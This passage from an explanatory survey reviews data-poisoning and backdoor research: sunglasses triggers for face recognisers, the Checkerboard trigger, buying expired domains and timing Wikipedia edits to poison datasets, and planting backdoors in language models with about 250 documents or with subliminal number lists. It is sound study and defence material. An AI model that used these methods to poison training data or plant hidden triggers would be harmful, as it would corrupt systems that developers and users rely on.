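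A company may also be able to repair a detector after training. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, found that a trigger shifts the outputs of certain neurons in a poisoned network. Their method identifies likely backdoor neurons and reverses the direction of those neurons' updates during a short round of extra training. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, it cut attack success from 100% to almost zero. They tested it against the attack of Severi and colleagues and against Jigsaw Puzzle, a backdoor that protects only one malware family. The repair is designed for neural networks, so it would not help a company that uses decision-tree models such as LightGBM.

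### Sunglasses and fake beards as triggers

An attacker cannot edit the image that a door camera sends to a face recogniser, but can choose what to wear. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary objects could act as triggers without appearing in the poisoned training images, in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*. Dao, Doan and Wong presented a revised version with new attacks, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, at the AAAI conference in 2026.

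In one example, an employee puts on a special pair of sunglasses so that the face recognition system identifies him as the chief executive. The poisons are correctly labeled photographs of the chief executive without sunglasses, whose pixels the attacker has slightly changed. To make them, the attacker needs photographs of the employee in the sunglasses and must know the design of the victim's network. The attacker must also be able to alter the chief executive's photographs in the training data, which is much harder than submitting one's own.

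No public dataset suited these tests, so the researchers photographed ten volunteers, nine men and one woman, all Asian. They took 3,344 ordinary pictures and 9,790 with one of seven accessories, including sunglasses, a fake beard, a hat and earrings. The 2026 version added photographs of 90 other people from a public collection.

In that version, the victim retrained all the layers of a network that already recognised faces. The attacker altered 26–30 photographs, with a perturbation bound of 16. These made up 10% of the pictures of the person to be impersonated but less than 0.3% of the training set. With poisons made by gradient matching, the network mistook the wearer for that person in 99.1% of the photographs with sunglasses and 100% of those with a fake beard. The attacks lowered normal accuracy by less than two percentage points.

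Simpler clean-label attacks failed. Adding correctly labelled photographs of the impersonated person wearing the same accessory never worked in this test. Turner and colleagues' method, using a digital picture of the accessory, succeeded at most 1% of the time when the victim retrained the whole network.

The 2026 success rates may be slightly too high, because Dao and colleagues used half of the trigger photographs to make the poisons but tested on all of them. However, the 2024 version kept its test photographs separate and found similar results for sunglasses. With the same bound and the same 10% share, gradient matching succeeded 98–100% of the time for five pairs of people.

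In the earlier tests, the attack's success also depended heavily on visible changes and on the people involved. When Dao and colleagues halved the bound to 8, success ranged from 0% for one pair to 98% for another. The best accessory also differed between pairs. A sticker on the face worked 65% of the time for one pair and never for another.

Amplifying the changes to the pixels makes the outline of the sunglasses or beard visible, which reveals how the poisons work. The changes also contain information about the wearer's face. In a separate experiment with larger changes, Dao and colleagues removed every photograph of the wearer from the training set and relabelled the poisons with the wearer's name. A network trained on this data recognised the wearer in 75% of real photographs of the wearer.

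For one pair, part of the backdoor already existed in the clean data, because the target (the person to be impersonated) wore black glasses in most of the training pictures. Without any poison, the network mistook the other person for the target in 26% of the photographs with sunglasses. Dao and colleagues then added 12 pictures of the target in the trigger sunglasses. These pictures were unaltered and correctly labelled, so a human reviewer would have no reason to reject them. In one test the error rate rose to 75%, but another table in the same paper gives an average of 35% for the same number of pictures.

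Objects that appear in different places and sizes make weaker triggers. In a test with 46 animal species, the attacker tried to make the network label a cat with a tennis ball as a koala, and a cat with a phone as a red panda. Gradient matching succeeded 75% of the time with the ball and 62% with the phone. Success also depended on what the attacker knew about the network's design. Tennis-ball poisons made for ResNet-18 worked 82% of the time on that design and less than 1% on three others. Poisons made with all four designs at once worked 87–94% of the time on three of them and 37% on the fourth.

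In a 2024 test of the attack on face recognition, two filters removed 62% and 73% of the poisons, but the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a set of 37 poisons, so the ten or so left by the second filter seem to have been enough. A third filter, spectral signatures, removed 97% and stopped the attack, but it also discarded about 20% of the clean photographs.

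### When other people set off the backdoor

Other people who wear sunglasses can activate the backdoor by accident. To measure this, Dao and colleagues collected another 8,104 photographs. They made two checks on networks they had poisoned by gradient matching, with success rates of 97.5–98.7%.

In the first check, other volunteers wore the trigger. The network misidentified them as the impersonated person in 13.9% of the photographs with sunglasses and 12.5% of those with a fake beard. In an office where several people wear sunglasses, someone would probably soon notice these errors. Dao and colleagues reduced them to 2.5% and 3.9% by designing the poisons to also make the network less likely to misidentify other people. The attack remained just as successful for the intended wearer.

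The second check tested the intended wearer with objects that resembled the trigger. Substitutes for the sunglasses almost never worked (0.7%), but substitutes for the fake beard worked about half the time. The researchers chose the substitutes by judgement, so these two figures are not a fair comparison of the accessories.

A developer could use the same weakness to look for a backdoor. Ordinary test photographs don't activate it, but photographs of many employees in sunglasses, hats and masks might show that the network repeatedly misidentifies people as the same person. This would work only if the developer happened to include the right kind of object, and it would work best against attackers who had not suppressed accidental activations.

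### A trigger that needs no training data

Most of the attacks above require the attacker to train a model or run a long optimisation. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Checkerboard* that a fixed pattern can work better. Their trigger makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker, in a chessboard pattern. It is the same for every image and does not depend on the victim's data or network.

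The pattern comes from a calculation about what would stand out most in a natural photograph. If δ is the trigger and Σ describes how pixel values normally vary together, the aim is to make δᵀΣ⁻¹δ as large as possible. This quantity is large when the trigger changes an image in a way that natural images rarely vary. An attacker without data can't calculate Σ, so Yang and colleagues replaced it with a general assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The problem then mainly becomes making

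Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)²

as large as possible, where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels and each gᵢ lies between −1 and 1. A pair contributes at most 4, when one pixel is 1 and the other is −1. In a two-by-two square, which has four neighbouring pairs, a checkerboard scores 16 and vertical stripes score 8.

The calculation doesn't prove that a network will learn the pattern, so the researchers tested whether one would. With a perturbation bound of 10 and 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 (0.04% of the training set), the trigger worked on 95.7% of test images from other classes. With one poisoned image, it worked on 74%. Random noise of the same strength worked less than 1% of the time. A pattern calculated from the full training data worked on 93.5%, so knowing the data gave the attacker no advantage in this test.

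Optimised attacks did much worse with the same 20 poisons and the same bound. The best comparable one succeeded 10% of the time, and the attack of Zeng and colleagues succeeded less than 1% of the time. Using so few poisons may favour Checkerboard, and the comparison doesn't show that the other attacks would fail with more.

Checkerboard also worked every time on a collection of celebrity photographs, with 20 poisons among 162,770 images. That network classified features such as smiling and heavy make-up and did not identify people, so the result does not show that the attack would work on a face recogniser. On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the attack needed 520 poisons and a bound of 16 to succeed 84% of the time. Those poisons made up only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the chosen class, and few outsiders could supply that much of a class.

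None of the seven defences in the main tests reliably removed the backdoor. One filter designed for clean-label backdoors found only one of the 20 poisons in CIFAR-10, while flagging 74% of the clean images. Blurring the images was more effective because it smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels. Strong blur cut the attack's success to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to 10–13% on the ImageNet classes. Yang and colleagues then switched to squares two pixels wide and used more poisons, which raised success to 51–71% on CIFAR-10 and 53–56% on the ImageNet classes.

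The result means that an attacker needs less skill. Preparing the poisons took less than a tenth of a second, while most of the optimised attacks took from about 17 minutes to more than a day. The attacker needs no graphics processor or knowledge of the victim's network, and could probably add the pattern with ordinary image software. The attacker must still get the poisons into the training data and add the trigger to the input when the network is in use. Someone who uploads a photograph controls its pixels and could add the trigger. At a door with a camera, the lens and the angle of the face would probably blur or distort such a fine pattern, so an attacker there would still need something like the sunglasses.

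## How poison enters data collected from the web

In almost all the experiments so far, the researchers put the poisons into the training data themselves. An outsider has to get someone else to collect them, which is hard when the data comes from many places. In the Google Images count described earlier, the five largest sources together supplied only 20 of the first 100 frog pictures and 36 of the first 100 dog pictures. Someone who posts poisons on one website and waits for a developer to collect them would probably supply very little of the data.

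*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to avoid this wait. Both work because the attacker can know in advance which web pages a developer will copy.

### Buying expired web addresses

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, not collections of image files. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses, each with a caption. Maintainers usually don't distribute the images, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Developers download them from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainers made the list.

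Some of the websites change hands before a developer downloads the pictures. People lease domain names, and if they stop paying, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the listed address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainers and the developer see different pictures at the same address. The attacker can change the picture but not the caption, which is part of the list.

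To find out how much data an attacker could buy, they looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. They then checked which of the expired domains were for sale. The table shows five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Addresses | On expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
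| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures, for $60 a year. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M came out during the study, and an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000 that same day. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, so some domains had expired before the release.

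The attack affects only developers who download the pictures after the attacker has bought the domains. Carlini and colleagues therefore bought six domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their servers returned an error message instead of a picture, so they did not poison any of these downloads.

### What a thousand replaced pictures can do

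Carlini and colleagues tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. They picked ten target images and a wrong label for each, such as "apple". For each target, they found 1,000 image addresses that had the label in the caption and were on domains an attacker could buy, and replaced those pictures with the target. The poisons for each target made up about 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for all ten targets would have cost no more than $1,000. They then trained a model that matches pictures with captions, and it gave six of the ten targets the chosen wrong label.

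A second test used captions labeled unsafe in the dataset. A filter for sexual content that relies on this kind of model then flagged nine of ten harmless pictures. Both results come from a single trained model and ten targets each, so the true success rates could be quite different.

These poisons were not clean-label, because a reviewer who saw a picture of something else captioned "apple" would notice the mismatch. Nobody reviews 400 million pictures, so the attacker doesn't need to hide the changes. The owner of an expired domain could also serve slightly altered pictures of real apples, which would pass a review, but Carlini and colleagues did not test this.

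Clean labels would matter more in a smaller collection that people do check, such as the face datasets, which name the person in each photograph. About $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting about 600 of the photographs in FaceScrub. The sunglasses attack in the previous section needed only 26–30 altered photographs, but they all had to show the same person, and the photographs on expired domains may show many different people. A luggage scanner is harder to poison this way, because its maker can train it on scans from its own machines.

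### Editing Wikipedia just before someone copies it

The second method, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, doesn't require the attacker to own anything. Many language models train on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, but volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia does not allow programs to copy the live site, so developers use the complete copies it publishes on a fixed schedule. If a malicious edit is present when Wikipedia copies the page, it stays in that copy even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later.

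The attacker has to predict when the program will reach a particular article. The English edition is copied on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs work in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order, and the whole job takes nearly a day. The pace hardly changes from one copy to the next, so

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

where tᵢ is the time at which the program copies article i and t₀ is the time at which the job starts. The label "prev" marks the same times for the previous copy. If the program reached an article five hours after the start last time, it will probably do so again this time. Wikipedia publishes the starting times, and an attacker can work out the rest from the public record of edits.

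To get a malicious edit into a copy of Wikipedia, an attacker must make it before the page is copied but late enough that volunteers don't have time to undo it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get within an hour of the right moment on average. In 18 months of edits, they found that about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. With the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would have ended up in the copy. The figure was higher in 22 of 35 other languages, with a maximum of 25.3%.

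The 6.5% is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit survives than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which is how it is often described. Poisoning that much would mean editing every article, and limits on the number of edits and bans on abusive users would stop an attacker long before that. The figure is only an estimate, because Carlini and colleagues considered it unethical to test the attack by editing real articles.

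### Which fixes have developers adopted?

A simple technical fix for split-view poisoning is for the maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash with each picture's address. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel gives a completely different code. Developers can then calculate the hash of each picture they download and discard the picture if the two hashes don't match.

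Carlini and colleagues recommended that the maintainers of all ten datasets provide hashes. By the time the paper appeared at a 2024 security conference, six datasets came with them: CC-3M, the related Conceptual 12M, and four from LAION. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

The hash check is optional, and developers have a good reason not to use it. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash, so a developer who required a match would lose about 62% of the available pictures. Most of the mismatched pictures had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Some hashes ignore small changes, but attackers can design poisons that evade them. Neither kind of hash can detect poison that was already online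 when the maintainers made the list.

Even where hashes exist, developers may not check them. The face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes before the study, but nearly all the download programs did not check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection.

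For Wikipedia, the paper proposes copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so this would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. The paper also suggests holding each copy for a day and applying any corrections trusted editors make in that time, which would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from about 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the schedule.

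### Why 250 documents can be enough

These routes are more worrying because an attacker doesn't need to poison a large share of a large language model's training text. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and its first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

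*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half that amount and on double it. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

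The attack was a backdoor meant to make a model write normally until it saw a trigger based on the word "sudo", and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

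The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the share of poisoned tokens, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 poisoned documents.

One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would make up for the extra clean text. This can't be the whole explanation, because changing the amount of clean text for models of the same size made little difference either. The clean documents also don't contain the trigger, so training on them may do little to weaken the model's response to it.

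The number of poisons also mattered in fine-tuning, a shorter stage in which developers train a finished model on examples of the answers they want. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch to German when a question contained the trigger. Whether they used 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisons for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. They ran each setting only one to three times, so they could have missed small differences between dataset sizes.

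They also fitted a formula to these results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisons. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 32 poisons with 1,000 examples and 37 with 100,000. Both figures are lower than the 50–90 in the experiments, perhaps partly because the printed constants are rounded. But the formula does show how little the required number grows with the size of the dataset.

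Training settings mattered more. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisons needed rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the size of the training steps. The order of the data also mattered. When a different model was trained on all the poisons first and then on 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor almost disappeared.

If each edit to Wikipedia has a 6.5% chance of ending up in a given copy, an attacker would need about 3,800 well-timed edits to get 250 poisoned documents into that copy. Editors would also notice gibberish faster than most vandalism. Putting the documents on ordinary websites would be easier, but the attacker would then depend on a developer collecting those pages and not filtering them out.

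### How far the result reaches

Press reports have overstated the result. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, for example, says that 250 documents are enough for a model of any size, but the largest model in the study had 13 billion weights. Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones, such as carrying out a harmful action in a particular situation, need more poison.

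They also didn't show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one test, they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. With 100 such examples, the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo worked less than 30% of the time, and in a model they had poisoned during pretraining it almost vanished. However, this training targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor could not choose the examples so well.

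Later evidence is less reassuring. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted in pretraining survived later training on clean data in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, and without the trigger they produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06% of samples, so an ordinary test before deployment would not have revealed the backdoor. The poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), earlier work found that some backdoors survive at shares as low as 0.01%. It is still unclear whether 250 documents can plant a lasting backdoor in a very large model.

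An attack's success also depends on which poisons are used. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model with a fixed number of poisons and varied only which ones. Across three kinds of backdoor, success ranged from 3% to 80%. Choosing the best set is difficult because poisons can duplicate or reinforce each other, and there are about 10²¹ ways to pick 9 poisons from 900. Muhamed and colleagues used a few hundred trial runs to train a second model to predict which sets would work, then tested only the most promising ones. This raised success by an average of 30 percentage points over the best methods that score each poison separately.

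Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents failed in pretraining, but they generated their poisons at random. An attacker who chose them carefully might need fewer, so the result doesn't show that 100 poisoned documents are safe.

### What does a clean label mean for text?

Text for pretraining has no separate labels. The model learns to predict each token from those before it, so the text is both the input and the correct answer. A reviewer can therefore check only whether a page looks like something a person might have written for an honest purpose. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would fail that check because they turn into gibberish halfway through. The attack also used a trigger, so it was neither clean-label nor targeted poisoning in the sense used for the luggage scanner.

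In fine-tuning, the answer to each question serves as the label. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) keeps the definition of clean-label poison from image research, so here it means a question with an answer that a careful reviewer would accept. A German answer to an English question would probably not qualify. The review also describes attacks in which the attacker changes nothing when the model is in use, which are the closest equivalent to an attack on one unaltered bag.

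### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) made poisons that a reviewer would find much harder to reject. They told Qwen3-8B, a small public language model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the answers that were plain lists of whole numbers, so the poisons contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists.

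The method relies on subliminal learning, an effect in which a model picks up a behavior from another model's unrelated output. It works when both models start from the same weights. With the poisons alone, the new model never answered Michael's everyday questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 number lists that the original model had generated for other users, the new model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

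The extra training did not cause the change. Training on the poisons alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and 20 times as many poisons produced at most 4% German. With a fixed total of 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisons and disappeared when all of them were poisons.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of telling two causes apart. In the poisons, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model can link German to either one, and it links it to the task. Everyday questions don't involve number lists, so the habit doesn't appear. The clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple statistical model gives the strength of the backdoor as

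L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to about 0.76. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the close match with the experiment is not evidence for the formula.

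When closely matching clean data is plentiful, the last term is close to zero and only the number of poisons matters. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues, although Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

Another experiment came closer to ordinary clean-label poisoning. In each poison, Michael asked for the name of a bird, and the answer was an obsolete name from an 1838 book, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". A reviewer might well accept these answers as correct. With 600 poisons alone, at most 10% of the model's answers to Michael's other questions sounded like they came from the 19th century. This rose to 72% after the researchers added 20,000 examples with bird names still in use. Another language model judged the answers, and Clarke and colleagues found it lenient. The attack did not depend on subliminal learning, because the names came directly from the book.

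In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, adding 9,000 clean digits also raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits the attacker had not poisoned. The poisoned digits had false labels, so a reviewer could have caught them.

A developer who buys data from several suppliers might test each batch by training a model on it alone. These results show that such a test can miss a backdoor that appears only when the batches are combined. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing names, templates and other features that identify a source before mixing the data, but they have not tested this. Apart from the digit network, they used only two small language models, and most of the experiments used the same trigger name.

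### Poisoning outside the laboratory

None of the real cases described here is a confirmed clean-label attack on a deployed security system, such as a malware detector or a face recogniser. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk about the dataset study, Carlini (2023) counted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning but "almost no 'real' attacks".

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already used expired domains to poison data. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In CC-3M, they found one, which belonged to a reseller and returned an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but they no longer had the original pictures for that dataset and could only compare summaries of their content, so they could have missed poisoned pictures that were only slightly altered.

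Some people now poison data openly, as a protest. Artists use a program called Nightshade to make small changes to their pictures before posting them, so that image generators learn less from them. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes the altered pictures as looking almost identical to the originals. This resembles clean-label poisoning, since a correct caption stays correct, but the artists want to discourage copying rather than cause one chosen error. Another tool, Silverer, lets people alter their own photographs to prevent their use in deepfakes. SoylentNews' *Is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?* attributes it to Monash University and the Australian Federal Police.

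Poison Fountain began in 2026. According to Futurism's *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, it gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead data-collecting programs to an endless supply of faulty computer code. Its organisers, who reportedly work for large US AI companies, say they want to damage AI systems because they consider them a threat to humanity. It is unclear how many websites have joined, and developers may be able to filter out the code. TechRadar notes that such filtering makes commercial chatbots hard to poison, but suggests that specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies may be easier targets because they often use narrower data and fewer checks.

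There has also been at least one political campaign. ExecutiveGov describes an attempt by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, to make chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, later found that popular chatbots cited websites linked to the network. Many chatbots search the web while answering and could have found the pages that way, so this does not prove that the campaign changed the models' training.

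## How poisoning relates to the debate over adversarial examples

The debate over the security of neural networks began with adversarial examples. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of images that a leading network had classified correctly. The network misclassified the changed images, although they usually looked the same to a person. Biggio and colleagues published work on evasion attacks in the same year. Researchers have since disagreed about whether real attackers would use such tiny changes and why networks are so sensitive to them. Both disagreements matter for poisoning because most clean-label attacks alter training images with the methods used to make adversarial examples.

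### Would a real attacker make tiny changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most papers on defences studied "toy games" unrelated to any particular security problem. In the usual game, the attacker receives an image and can make only changes that people would hardly notice. Real attackers are seldom so restricted. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will accept a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. A malware author only has to keep the program working. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to describe at least one realistic attacker who would have to follow the rules those researchers assume.

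*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) raises a similar doubt about the word "robust". Most research calls a network robust if it correctly classifies a certain share of altered test images, but it is unclear what this means for a deployed system.

Apruzzese and colleagues put the objection more bluntly: "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to design an adversarial example. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient-based attacks as impractical against systems that look for intruders in network traffic, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients. But it points out that simple changes are easy to generate without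 knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the ones that work best. The objection therefore applies to only one way of finding adversarial examples.

Doubts about whether real attackers calculate gradients also apply to poisoning, since feature collision, MetaPoison and gradient matching all calculate them, often on a substitute network. The Checkerboard backdoor is an exception because its pattern needs no gradients.

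Gilmer and colleagues also note that poisoning a training set works only on systems that learn from data, while adversarial examples are not specific to machine learning. Camouflage fools people, and a carefully designed input can fool a program with hand-written rules.

### Defects or useful patterns?

The second disagreement is about the cause of the errors. Many researchers had treated adversarial examples as flaws, caused by too little training data or by the huge number of possible images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that images contain patterns that people can't recognise but that help to predict the class. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and an attacker can reverse them with small changes to the image.

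"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number f(x) calculated from an image x. With the two classes labeled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose the classes are dogs and fish, and an attacker can lower a feature's average from 0.1 to −0.1. The feature is useful but not robust, because after the attack a pattern that used to indicate a dog indicates a fish.

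Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building a training set in which only the fragile patterns matched the labels:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a new class for it, such as "cat".
2. They changed the pixels slightly until a normally trained network classified the image as a cat.
3. They changed the label to "cat", and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

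To a person, almost all the labels in this training set look wrong. When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the new network still classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a second version, they gave every image in a class the same new label, so all the dogs were labeled "cat". The network still got 43.7% right. This result is more striking because a network that had learned from the visible content would have called dogs cats and got almost everything wrong.

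The explanation also accounts for adversarial examples that fool networks they were not designed for. Two networks trained on similar data probably learn some of the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the second relabelled dataset. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from that dataset. Shared patterns may also help poisons made on a substitute network work on the victim's network, although this experiment did not test poisons.

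Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights rather than to patterns in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that adversarial examples arise because networks store more features than they can keep separate. The dispute is unresolved, and there may well be more than one cause.

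### Attackers who can't alter the input

An evasion test assumes that the attacker can change the input while the model is in use. Shafahi and colleagues argue that such tests reveal little about attackers who can't. The retailer in the spam-filter example can't edit the competitor's emails, and a visitor at a staffed security desk can't wear a disguise to fool the face recogniser, because the guard would notice. But both could poison the training data, the retailer by sending its own emails and the visitor by posting altered photographs online for a data-collecting program to find.

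The guard would probably also stop someone who needed sunglasses or a fake beard to activate a backdoor. That leaves targeted poisoning, which usually requires the attacker to know the target in advance. The retailer may be able to predict the target by subscribing to the competitor's emails, since the next one may look much like the last. But the visitor can't know exactly what picture the camera at the desk will take, a problem that also limited the attack on the turntable cars.

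The spam example has a different weakness. If the filter learns from users' reports, the retailer could poison it with false labels, without using any mathematics, by getting people to report the competitor's emails as spam.

A sceptic can also reply that poisoning just moves the attacker's difficulties to an earlier stage. The attacker needs access to the data before training, and has to guess what the developer will collect and hope the poisons survive. Someone who attacks a finished system can often try again, while a poisoner may have to wait for the next training run. The developer can also spoil the attack by accident. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that poisons prepared on a substitute network lose their accuracy if the victim trains differently, and that a new learning rate or optimiser setting can be enough. The low success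 rates in the retests described earlier support this point.

A poisoner has to act before the developer trains the model, but this helps only a developer who is already looking for poisons. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a defender who sees the attacker's method before building the model has a large advantage, because the defender can collect examples and train against them. A victim of targeted poisoning gets no such warning.

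### How a correctly labelled adversarial example moves the target

Shafahi and colleagues note that a feature-collision poison is itself an adversarial example, because a clean network would misclassify it. An evasion attacker would show such a picture to the finished network, whereas a poisoner adds it to the training set with its correct label, so training has to correct the misclassification.

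A simple classifier with two features shows how the correction can affect another picture. The first feature measures visible content and the second measures a fragile pattern. Both are positive for dogs and negative for fish. The classifier adds them up, with a weight of 1 each, and answers "dog" if the score is above zero. A training step on the poison then adds half of its feature values to the weights, which become 1.5 and −0.5:

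| Picture | Visible content | Fragile pattern | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary fish | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Poison (a dog) | 1 | −3 | −2 | 3 |
| Target (a fish) | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 | 0.25 |

Before the step, the classifier mislabels the poison but labels the target correctly. Afterwards it labels the poison correctly, but it treats the fragile fish pattern as weak evidence for a dog. The target has a lot of this pattern and little clear visible content, so the classifier labels it a dog. It still classifies the ordinary dog and fish correctly.

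In the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the labels matched the fragile patterns but not the visible content. In a clean-label poison, the label matches the visible content, so a human reviewer approves it, but the network also learns from a pattern that points to the wrong class.

The resemblance is looser for gradient matching. Its poisons only have to push the weights in a direction that helps the attacker, and they don't need to be close to the target in a clean network's feature space. When Geiping and colleagues plotted one such attack, the poisons clustered on the opposite side of feature space from the target.

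### Training a network on adversarial examples alone

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to fool a network trained on clean data, with a perturbation bound of 8, and kept the correct labels. They then trained new networks from scratch on these adversarial examples. The attacker did not need to know the victim network's design or training settings.

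Training on the altered images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size lowered it only to 90.52%, so the harm came from the particular changes to the pixels. The clean images were the adversarial examples for this network, which correctly classified 99.99% of the altered training images but only 6.16% of the same images without the changes.

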